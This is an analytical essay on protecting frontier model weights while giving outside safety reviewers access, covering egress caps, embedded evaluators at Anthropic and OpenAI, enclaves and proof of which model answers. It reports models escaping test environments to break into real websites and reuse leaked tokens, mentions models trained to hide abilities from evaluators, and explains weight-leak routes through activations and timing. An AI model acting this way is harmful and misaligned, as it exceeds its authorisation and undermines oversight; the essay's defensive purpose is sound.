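Hurel and colleagues recommend "no-export environments" to protect against theft but don't say how much data a review should be allowed to release. Taken literally, the term would stop reviewers from taking away their own findings. In practice, reviewers need to export some data, and for many reviews 10 megabytes would be plenty.

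### Access that nobody revokes

A rate limit without an end date is much weaker than it looks. At 10 kilobytes a second, a reviewer connected continuously for four weeks could take out:

10⁴ bytes per second × 2,419,200 seconds ≈ 24 gigabytes

Under the rate limit, 24 gigabytes could leave during a review, which is 2.4% of a one-terabyte model. If nobody closes the connection afterward, the whole model could leave in about three years. A cap on the total data sent out in each review prevents this, and so does an account that expires.

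Hurel and colleagues illustrate this risk with a folder that an Anthropic contractor left open to the public, but that was an accidental exposure. A better example comes from outside AI. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes a simulated attack that the agency carried out on an American infrastructure organisation at the organisation's request. The agency's team first emailed malicious files to 13 employees. One opened the files, but a security control blocked the attack. The team then found a web shell, a small program that lets someone run commands on a server remotely, left over from a third party's earlier security assessment.

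An outside assessment meant to improve the organisation's security had left behind a web shell, and the organisation's defenders didn't know it was there. CISA's team used it to reach several internal servers within a week. About two weeks after getting in, the team controlled a machine that manages logins for the organisation's Windows network. The web shell was not the only failure, because the defenders had also known about a flaw on the server that hosted it and had not fixed it.

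Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, checklists for the end of a review and searches for dormant accounts. These measures would deal with forgotten logins but might well have missed the web shell, which wasn't an account. A developer that lets reviewers run their own code should therefore also wipe the machines they used after the review ends.

### When a reviewer's test environment fails

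Several failures at outside testers came to light in July and August 2026. In each case a model got out of its test environment, and no thief was involved. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, was running "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model looks for hidden information by breaking into a simulated system. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models were told they had no internet access, but Irregular's environment was connected by mistake. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. The model broke into the real website through a basic flaw, then found and used login details for it.

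Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own past test runs and found three similar incidents. They involved six runs, all connected with Irregular, according to CyberScoop. That is about one run in 23,500, but it isn't a failure rate for reviewers in general, because every case came from one partner's environment. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* that Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of a model getting into outside systems without permission in September.

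Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the test environment online. Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical control on their list, but here the isolation that failed was in the tester's environment, and neither company had made sure that it worked. The tester's mistake affected more than one developer, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both sent models to Irregular.

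The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the filters that block hacking. It found 19 events in which models went beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model reused a login token that another company's agent had left in public. In the other, it made a server in the test environment reachable from the internet. OpenAI says that the institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and contained the activity within about an hour. Anthropic found the incidents at Irregular only by going back through old runs, so monitoring outgoing data helped the institute detect the problem sooner.

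OpenAI's account mentions no loss of weights in either case. The failures are still relevant to the risk of theft, because they show that a specialist security company can wrongly believe an environment is isolated. If Irregular had stored a copy of the weights there, it would have relied on isolation that didn't exist. The models also did all of this without a dishonest person directing them, so a reviewer who holds a capable model has to consider what the model itself might send out.

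Anthropic responded to the incidents by signing an agreement for METR, an outside organization, to investigate them for an initial eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information.

### Has anyone stolen weights through a safety reviewer?

No theft of a closed frontier model's weights through a contracted safety reviewer has been publicly confirmed as of October 2026. In the closest case, Meta gave copies of its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including the weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues say that the researchers had received it for safety and security work. They class the leak as an accidental exposure because Meta didn't intend it, though somebody presumably uploaded the file on purpose.

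The LLaMA leak is weak evidence about the risk from a single reviewer with a contract and a secured machine, because Meta had shared the model with a wider group and with few protections. It is better evidence about what happens after a released copy leaks: Meta could not get the model back.

The lack of other cases is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If all 30 of the AI Security Institute's assessments from 2023 to 2025 involved closed models and none led to a theft, then by the rule of thumb for zero events, the true rate is below 3/30, or 10% per assessment, with 95% confidence. No developer would accept a 10% chance of losing its weights, so 30 assessments without a theft are too few to show that the risk is acceptable. They also provide little evidence about deeper access, because white-box access to closed models was still untried in January 2026.

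## What does on-site access give reviewers, and what does it protect?

With on-site access, reviewers work in the developer's offices, on its computers and behind its network controls, so the developer doesn't have to create another copy of the weights or rely on security at someone else's site. Anthropic and OpenAI both began admitting small teams on roughly these terms in 2026. The reported terms cover documents, interviews and publication in detail, but barely cover whether reviewers may read activations or fine-tune a model.

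### What stays inside

The AI safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review between 21 July and 11 August 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, both researchers were accompanied on site and used OpenAI devices that "never left the premises".

Rules like these close most of the routes an outside attacker could take through a reviewer. A hacker who breaks into the reviewer's office finds no weights there. Nobody has to trust a testing company to isolate its environment correctly, as OpenAI and Anthropic had trusted Irregular. The developer's own isolation can still fail. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any mistake by an outside tester.

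The remaining risk is from insiders, which calls for at least SL3. But the developer needs controls on its employees anyway, and the same approvals, logs and limits on copying can cover six more people at little extra cost. If the developer gave the reviewer a copy of the weights, someone would have to build all of those controls again at the reviewer's site.

The security of on-site access depends largely on whether the equipment stays on site. Anthropic has issued work laptops to METR's staff, and it isn't clear from press reports whether staff may take them home. If they may, a laptop could be stolen off site, a risk that OpenAI's summer rules would have ruled out.

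### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic reasoned that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because details of computing and training are commercially sensitive and some other information could help malicious actors. It would therefore let evaluators see such material and publish their conclusions.

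According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools "broadly comparable" to those of its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to alignment colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of permanently stationing examiners inside large banks.

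Reuters describes three tiers of access:

| Tier | What evaluators can do | Publication | Known members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, reviewing one chapter of a Risk Report |
| 2 | Work with more information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and evaluators can object in public | None reported |
| 3 | Work with employee-like access | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

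Accounts differ on whether METR can see the model's architecture. The longer Reuters report says it can't, while the shorter reports list the architecture only among the things that METR may not publish. Reviewers who can see the architecture could write new experiments on the activations even if they may not describe it, but without seeing it they would probably have to use tools that Anthropic had already built.

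None of these reports mentions activations, fine-tuning or weight files. Access "comparable to the risk-assessment teams" would cover this kind of work only if those teams do it, and Anthropic may well keep interpretability research in a different team. Reading the weight files is the least likely of the three to be covered, because a reviewer could have the same access as most employees and still be unable to read them.

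### What METR saw at Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published the first large piece of work to come out of this sort of access, an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the work began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. The assessment is therefore better evidence of what reviewers can do with a company's internal records than of how the new terms work in practice.

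METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a secondary summary, reports that the work involved about two and a half full-time staff and fifteen interviews. That staffing equals roughly 28 person-weeks over the eleven weeks. The staff examined benchmark results, training compute, headcount and figures on how much Anthropic's researchers use AI.

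METR's reviewers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Inside access changed the estimate. Anthropic's published document on its Haiku 5.5 model had given 1.7, and METR's benchmark estimate was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic hasn't released. METR could also check the basis for more exciting claims. In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought, and because one person working faster doesn't mean the company speeds up by the same amount.

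All of this came from records and conversations. METR could have done it without access to a model's internals, so we can't tell from the assessment whether on-site reviewers get useful white-box access.

The public can check little of METR's review, because Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that the analysis of possible bottlenecks was removed. METR had seen no sign of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it also said that its understanding had changed several times and that it wasn't confident.

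McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap and so worsen the danger METR worries about. The argument is reasonable, but it would justify redacting almost any detailed evidence about fast progress.

METR still disagreed with its host under this arrangement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of that report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

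Access to a company's systems also lets reviewers look for weaknesses in those systems, not only in its models. METR says that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

### OpenAI's first phase

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire as the four assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company said they would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

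OpenAI's protocols for the phase include one for a "secure, on-site environment". Transluce, one of the assessors, gives the clearest description of it in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff will work in a temporary workspace at OpenAI, using devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides. OpenAI must approve each person beforehand and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce doesn't mention escorts or say whether the devices must stay in the building, as they did in the summer pilot.

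Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. They will examine four claims about whether OpenAI's models would secretly work against their developers:

1. Training didn't reward such behaviour.
2. Strong tests don't bring it out.
3. The models haven't tried it during use inside the company.
4. If a model did reason about it, OpenAI would be able to detect that reasoning.

The Apollo researchers can query intermediate checkpoints and see relevant code, data and the results of training runs, including the models' reasoning and the rewards they received, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. That access works fairly well for checking the first three claims. The fourth is harder to check without activations. Apollo Research asked for these in May, but the reported terms of its pilot don't mention them.

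Transluce has six weeks from early December to judge whether OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. It gets a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with their raw written reasoning and many transcripts of past runs. It may use "some" of its own tools and tests. It can ask OpenAI for more access, and will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can't publish results on internal-only models. Those results go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, along with the rest of the unredacted findings.

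METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR may sample from checkpoints of that run, read records of what the model did and what the monitors flagged, and run "elicitation experiments", which try to draw out behaviour that ordinary tests miss. METR sets its own priorities within those limits.

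Goodfire, which makes interpretability tools, is the exception. Its researchers will use the company's own platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models during training.

| Reviewer | Reported access | Experiments on internals | Fine-tuning | Reading weight files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, embedded team | Tools and systems similar to the risk teams' | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
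| METR at Anthropic, November assessment | Company data, test results, interviews | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Queries to checkpoints, code, training data and results | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Queries to a few models, raw reasoning, transcripts | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| METR at OpenAI | Sampling from checkpoints, training and monitoring records | Not reported | Not reported, though "elicitation" can include it | Not reported |
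| Goodfire at OpenAI | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Analysis yes, alteration not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Where fine-tuning is "not reported", the company may still allow it. But fine-tuning has been the most productive technique in the published experiments, so an assessor who had secured it would probably mention it.

Goodfire may be the first outside group with white-box access to a leading closed model, since Charnock and colleagues knew of none in January. Its work also looks the least like an outside check, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work, and relays a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned that down, which is some evidence of its independence. Still, the three assessors whose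 main job is to report to the public have no reported access to the internals.

### Short of what Altman promised

Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to employee-level access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who objects that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that "nobody has access to internal Slack". Apollo Research may hold substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved, and it must bring OpenAI in first if anyone else approaches its team.

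Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, the team may report that. OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

METR got less than it had proposed in October, when it said that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote where OpenAI concedes that the agreed scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal. The article argues that an investigation isn't independent when the company under investigation has the final say on much of it and can give each assessor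 different terms.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Transluce's agreement partly supports this, since both sides intend a broader assessment in early 2027. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, wrote that they were getting deep access to "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". I think Mowshowitz is roughly right that the reviews are worth having, that nobody forced OpenAI to hold them, and that they don't meet the September promise.

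Restricting reviewers to talking with an approved list of employees does not protect the weights, because no one can transfer a terabyte file in conversation. A company that wants such a list must be protecting its methods or its reputation.

### Know-how leaves with people

In October, Reuters reported that AI companies feared evaluators working on site could take proprietary information to rivals. RAND's 2024 security levels don't cover this risk, but RAND published a separate report in 2026 on algorithmic insights, which are ideas about model design and training that a competitor could use to build its own model.

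An egress limit that holds back the weights for years does almost nothing here. An idea about training may fit on one page of notes, or about 3 kilobytes. At a limit of 10 kilobytes a second:

3,000 bytes ÷ 10,000 bytes per second = 0.3 seconds

A reviewer who has understood an idea can take it away without sending anything. Even an honest reviewer could reveal it, since someone who has learned that an approach failed at one company will find it hard to advise another as though they didn't know.

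On-site access therefore protects the weights better than the other two arrangements, but it probably exposes the most know-how. A reviewer who receives a released copy learns the architecture but not how the developer trained the model. A reviewer in the office may read the source code, see results from unreleased models and hear in casual conversation which experiments worked. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so one small organisation could learn the secrets of two competitors. It could assign different people to each, but there is no mention in the reports of either company requiring this.

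OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and "cool off periods". A cooling-off period normally stops someone from moving straight into a related job. One that covered rival developers would help, since training methods go out of date, but a reviewer could still tell a rival what they had learned. METR has published a general account of how it protects confidential information. Beyond that, a developer has to rely on contracts, the reviewers' wish to be invited back, and limits on what it shows them.

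The last of these weakens the review most. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and companies told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to assessing its models' risks. In METR's November assessment, for example, whatever was making Anthropic faster was both the company's most valuable secret and the main thing METR had come to find out. Anthropic showed METR much of the evidence and then redacted it, which seems better than withholding it from the start, because at least one outsider has seen it.

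### What on-site work costs a review

Travel is the most obvious cost. METR is based in Berkeley, a short trip from the San Francisco offices of both companies, but most of the world's possible reviewers live much further away. Six people staying for four months at an assumed $200 a night would spend:

6 × 120 × $200 = $144,000

Lodging alone comes to between a quarter and a half of the estimated price of a whole AAL-1 audit. To protect its independence, Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI does cover Transluce's computing, devices and workspace, but travel isn't listed among the covered costs.

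The number of reviewers is a more serious limit. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigated on site. They had six days in total, two at first and the rest when OpenAI invited them back twice. That is at most 18 person-days, compared with about 500 for Apollo Research's pilot if all six people work full time. The three investigators had far more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

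Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs makes the same complaint about Anthropic's arrangement in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says, because employee-level access brings an employee-level volume of documents, and whatever the six don't reach goes unreviewed. Banks, he says, get whole teams of examiners and rotate them. Krell sells security services and may have an interest in larger audits, but the volume of documents per reviewer supports his point. Admitting more people isn't a simple remedy, because each one is another insider with knowledge of how the lab works.

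Reviewers on company machines also can't count on using their own tools. Transluce may bring some and Goodfire uses its own platform, so OpenAI doesn't ban outside tools. But a developer that takes security seriously has to inspect outside code before running it on systems that can access the weights, and a slow inspection could take up much of a six-week review.

Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, and METR used them mostly to analyse Anthropic's data, so METR was in effect using Claude to help judge evidence about Claude. Nothing suggests that this distorted the results. Reviewers could check for distortion by repeating the analysis with another company's model, but a developer that won't let its data leave its premises is unlikely to allow that.

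Finally, the developer can watch the reviewers work. It owns the laptops and the network, and good security practice requires it to log who opens what. From those logs, it can also see which suspicion a reviewer is following, which files they read twice and which employees they talked to. A developer could use this to prepare its answers, or to fix one embarrassing fault before the report appears while leaving the general weakness in place. No report accuses Anthropic or OpenAI of doing so. Employees may still prefer not to disclose something awkward on a company system, and METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. For tests of the model itself, reviewers can withhold their best questions until the day of the test.

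## Can reviewers run experiments on the internals remotely without receiving the weights?

Academics already run experiments on the internals of open-weight models hosted on someone else's machines. The same method would work on a closed model, but in the first published November 2026 trial with one, outside reviewers only tested the model's replies to prompts. A developer that wants to offer access to the internals needs a way to filter the results, and reviewers need a way to confirm which model they are working on.

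### Sending the experiment to the weights

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service funded by the US National Science Foundation, hosts large open-weight models. Researchers use it through a free code library called nnsight. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe how an experiment runs:

1. The researcher writes code that reads or changes chosen values inside the model, and marks the results to keep.
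2. Instead of running the code, nnsight converts it into an "intervention graph", which lists the operations and the points where they connect to the model. It sends this to NDIF as a text file.
3. NDIF already has the model loaded. It inserts the researcher's operations between the model's own steps and runs everything together.
4. The researcher receives the marked results.

In one example experiment, a researcher sets three neurons in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to 10 while the model processes "The truth is the". The model then produces "lie" instead of "truth". The experiment takes three lines of code, and the researcher doesn't have to load the model's 8 billion weights.

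The graph can't contain loops, so a researcher can't use a value from layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same run, because layer 10 has already finished. Otherwise the format allows nearly everything a researcher could do with a local copy of the model, including computing gradients and training.

NDIF sends little data over the network because it runs the researcher's calculations on the servers that host the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared it with Petals, which spreads a model across many people's computers and sends activations to the researcher, who alters them and sends them back. They tested both systems with activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one run into another to see which ones affect the answer. NDIF was much faster because it calculated the final score on the server and returned only that. In a separate test, the connection to NDIF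 added about the same delay regardless of model size.

NDIF doesn't host closed models, though Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say companies could technically offer the same service. Anthropic has had a system called Garçon since at least 2021, which lets its own researchers inspect and alter models on a remote cluster. Garçon runs whatever code the user writes, which is more freedom than a developer would want to give an outsider. A developer can check an intervention graph more easily, because it lists every operation in advance.

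But harmless-looking operations can leak weights, because someone with enough of a layer's inputs and outputs can calculate its weight table. Being able to set the inputs, as in the "truth" experiment, makes this easier. If one input is set to 1 and all the others to 0, the output is one column of the table. NDIF has little reason to prevent this, since its users can get the weights elsewhere. A developer with a closed model would have to restrict the results reviewers receive as well as the operations they can run.

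### A filter for the results

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a design presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, adds controls of this kind. It has three parts:

- Confidential computing, as at SL4, keeps the model in protected memory.
- An Evaluation Instrumentation Interface gives reviewers a standard set of signals about the model's internals without revealing the raw weights.
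- A "governed egress pipeline" controls what leaves the system and so limits how much of the model anyone could extract.

The design can be set up in three ways, which differ in whom the parties have to trust. Only the hardware layer exists as a working product. The paper calls it production-ready but describes the interface as "a concrete design that requires implementation and empirical validation". The design's limit on extraction therefore comes from analysis, and nobody has yet tested it against a reviewer who is trying to steal the model. The paper proposes a small pilot facility as the next step.

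A cap on the total data released across all experiments limits how much of the weights a reviewer can extract, whatever code they run. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues report that Anthropic has adopted upload limits on the same principle.

The cap works only if the hardware protects the weights and the developer counts every route by which data can leave, including timing, which is easy to miss. A reviewer's program could send one bit by finishing in either one second or two. At one bit a second, it would send about 300 kilobytes in four weeks, which is far less than a terabyte of weights but more than enough for a password. The developer could close this route by returning results at fixed times.

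### Hiding the tests from the developer

Reviewers also have information to protect, including their test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that debates about access have focused on the developer's security and overlooked the reviewer's. A developer that sees the test questions could train its model to pass or, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns, to hide an ability when it encounters those questions.

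Test questions can also end up in training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of this for about half of the 31 models it examined. Contracts and promises not to keep logs reduce the risk, but an ordinary hosted service still receives the questions in readable form.

Confidential computing can hide the questions from the developer as well as the weights from the reviewer. The protected area is called an enclave, and it works roughly like this:

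1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops.
3. As the software loads, each layer takes a hash of the next. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one character of the software changes.
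4. The chip signs the hashes together with a random number that the checker has just supplied, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report. This signed statement is the attestation.
5. The developer and the reviewer each compare the hashes with the ones they expect. They can work these out by building the same software from its public source code.
6. If everything matches, the developer sends in the weights and the reviewer sends in the questions, both over encrypted connections. The enclave runs the program they agreed on, releases the result and shuts down.

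This protects both sides only if the company that runs the machines and the chip's manufacturer don't work together against them. Researchers have also defeated hardware of this kind with physical attacks, so it still matters who can touch the machine.

Trask and colleagues' design lets each side learn the following:

| Material | Developer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Supplies them | Can't see them |
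| Test questions | Can't see them | Supplies them |
| Code that runs the model | Supplies it | Can read it, apart from redacted parts |
| Code that runs and scores the tests | Can read it, apart from redacted parts | Supplies it |
| Results | Receives them if both sides agree | Receives them if both sides agree |

Someone could use redacted code to smuggle data out, so the design requires the enclave to confirm that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send anything over the network. Both sides must approve the code before it runs. If they need to make their programs work together first, each can give the other a mock version of its model or test.

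Hiding the reviewer's questions from the developer makes the reviewer harder to supervise. A developer that can't read the prompts won't notice if someone misuses the model, and it can't search encrypted results for disguised weights. It can still count the bytes that leave the enclave, but any check on their content would have to run inside, using code that the reviewer has also approved.

### The trials so far

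OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, ran a trial in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). According to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the trial used an enclave on Nvidia's H100 chip, and Anthropic provided GPT-2, an open-source model that was already several years out of date, as a stand-in for its own. The test used a five-row sample of a public biology dataset.

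*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the evaluation took less than two hours once everything was in place. The trial involved five questions and nothing secret, so it was too small to measure speed or security. It did show that a government body and an AI company could each approve or refuse every calculation.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves that lets users verify the results of safety benchmarks. The prototype doesn't support multiple graphics chips, which large models need, and according to the paper, users still have to trust the hardware provider.

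The trial that Trask and colleagues published in November 2026 used a proprietary model and private test questions. Google DeepMind supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which ran on a single H100. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it with questions on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had ever processed these questions, which came from the reserve set of the AILuminate benchmark. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts on harmful content. Trask and colleagues believe this was the first time an enclave had protected one organisation's proprietary model of this class and another's private test from each other.

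The reviewers still had to trust Google a good deal. AVERI couldn't inspect all the code, because the team decided that rewriting Gemini's software to use only open-source parts would take too much work. AVERI accepted this limit. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

Enclaves are meant to protect users from whoever runs the machines. In this trial, Google ran the machines, owned the model and checked the attestation, so the usual assumption that the operator has no reason to cheat was much weaker. The setup probably made it less likely that the questions would leak into training by accident. It gave less protection against a developer determined to read them, and the paper's claim of "cryptographic guarantees" is too strong for the system as tested.

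Trask and colleagues, citing Nvidia, put the slowdown from the enclave at less than 5%. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave hosting, reports a higher figure for white-box work. The policy group Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 chips. It used vllm-lens, an interpretability library from the UK's AI Security Institute, and measured an overhead of 33% to 38%.

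Tinfoil says Nvidia's confidential computing normally adds 5% to 7% overhead, and attributes the rest to the interpretability software. If the total overhead applies to running time, an experiment that takes 10 hours without it would take a little under 14. That is a modest delay for a review that occupies several people for weeks.

Hardware still limits which models reviewers can test this way. Trask and colleagues leave clusters of many machines to future work. According to elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Google's own AI chips (TPUs) didn't support confidential computing as of late 2025. A developer that normally runs its model on such chips would have to move it to other hardware for the review and then show that it behaves the same way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) said it was unclear how well existing enclaves would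 withstand a determined attacker, which is a reason for caution about the ICML paper's phrase "production-ready".

But Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than computing costs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly describes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in place. Developers may build part of the system for other reasons. Anthropic, for example, wants confidential computing to protect its weights from theft and show that users' data stays private.

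### Which model is on the other end?

A remote reviewer can't see the file that the developer loads. The developer could host a safer checkpoint than the one it sells, or load the wrong one by mistake.

The simplest safeguard is a hash of the weights. The developer records the hash when it finishes a checkpoint, and if the hosted copy has the same hash, the two files are almost certainly identical. The reviewer doesn't have the file, so something the reviewer trusts has to calculate the hash. An enclave can do this, but the attestation that Trask and colleagues describe covers the software but not the weights, which the developer uploads afterwards. The approved program would therefore have to hash the weights and report the result.

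A matching hash doesn't show that customers get the same model. Developers often serve a compressed version, which has a different hash even if nobody intended to deceive. The hash also doesn't cover the standing instructions or safety filters, which can change the model's behaviour a lot.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduces FlashProve, a prototype for checking the replies themselves. It uses a zkSNARK, a short cryptographic proof that shows a calculation was done correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the weights, and then attaches a proof to a reply. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the reply can use the proof to check that the committed model produced that reply.

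Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports results for Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion parameters. One H100 chip processed about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was 18.78 megabytes, and checking it took about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Preparing the commitment, a one-time step for the whole model, took 39 minutes. FlashProve would need about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens on this model, whereas another system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours, according to Anthropic's technical report as summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

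Proving a reply still takes 72 to 94 times as much computing per chip as producing it normally, so a reviewer would probably check a sample. Suppose the developer substitutes another model for 1% of replies, and the reviewer picks 300 replies at random and asks for proofs afterwards. The chance of catching at least one substitution is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

At 1,024 tokens each, these proofs would take about 47 minutes on one chip and produce 5.6 gigabytes of outgoing data. That is over 500 times the size of 10,000 short test results, so an egress limit would have to allow for that much.

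The prototype isn't ready for this use. Its main restrictions, according to Infobae, are that it handles at most 1,024 tokens, works only with mixture-of-experts models (which use part of the network for each token), and doesn't hide the architecture. Its proofs also cover a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the highest-scoring token, while companies normally serve models with decimal arithmetic and some randomness.

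Even without the randomness, the two versions often disagree. On two sets of text, the whole-number model's first choice differed from the normal model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions, according to *Sable* (2026), which presents a rival system. If the differences were independent, the chance that a 100-token reply would match throughout is, at the lower rate:

0.932¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.09%

Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports a test of this on 192 stored replies from a normally run model. None matched the whole-number model's first choices at every position, so an honest developer would fail the check unless it served the whole-number version to its customers.

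Other systems aim to fix some of these problems. A *Sable* proof covers every token in a reply, including random choices made from a fixed seed, and the point where the reply stops. FlashProve, by contrast, accepts a truncated reply as valid. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) claims to prove replies from an ordinary service without changing how it runs or disclosing hidden prompts. Tests on five models rejected no honest calculation in millions of checks, which shows that the method tolerates normal rounding. A test with dishonest providers would be needed to show that it catches them in practice.

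A reviewer with a hosted copy could already use a method that takes less computation. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes recomputation, where someone independently reruns a request to check whether the answer matches. The reviewer could send the same prompts, with the same random seed, to the public service and to an enclave whose weights have a known hash. Rounding would cause a few differences, but the answers should differ much more often if the models were different. The developer would have to disclose the seed and the standing instructions.

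FlashProve also proves only that a given model generated a reply, not that a probe score or a set of activations came from that model. Reviewers need attestation for experiments on the internals, because it can cover whatever program they run.

### What survives the filter?

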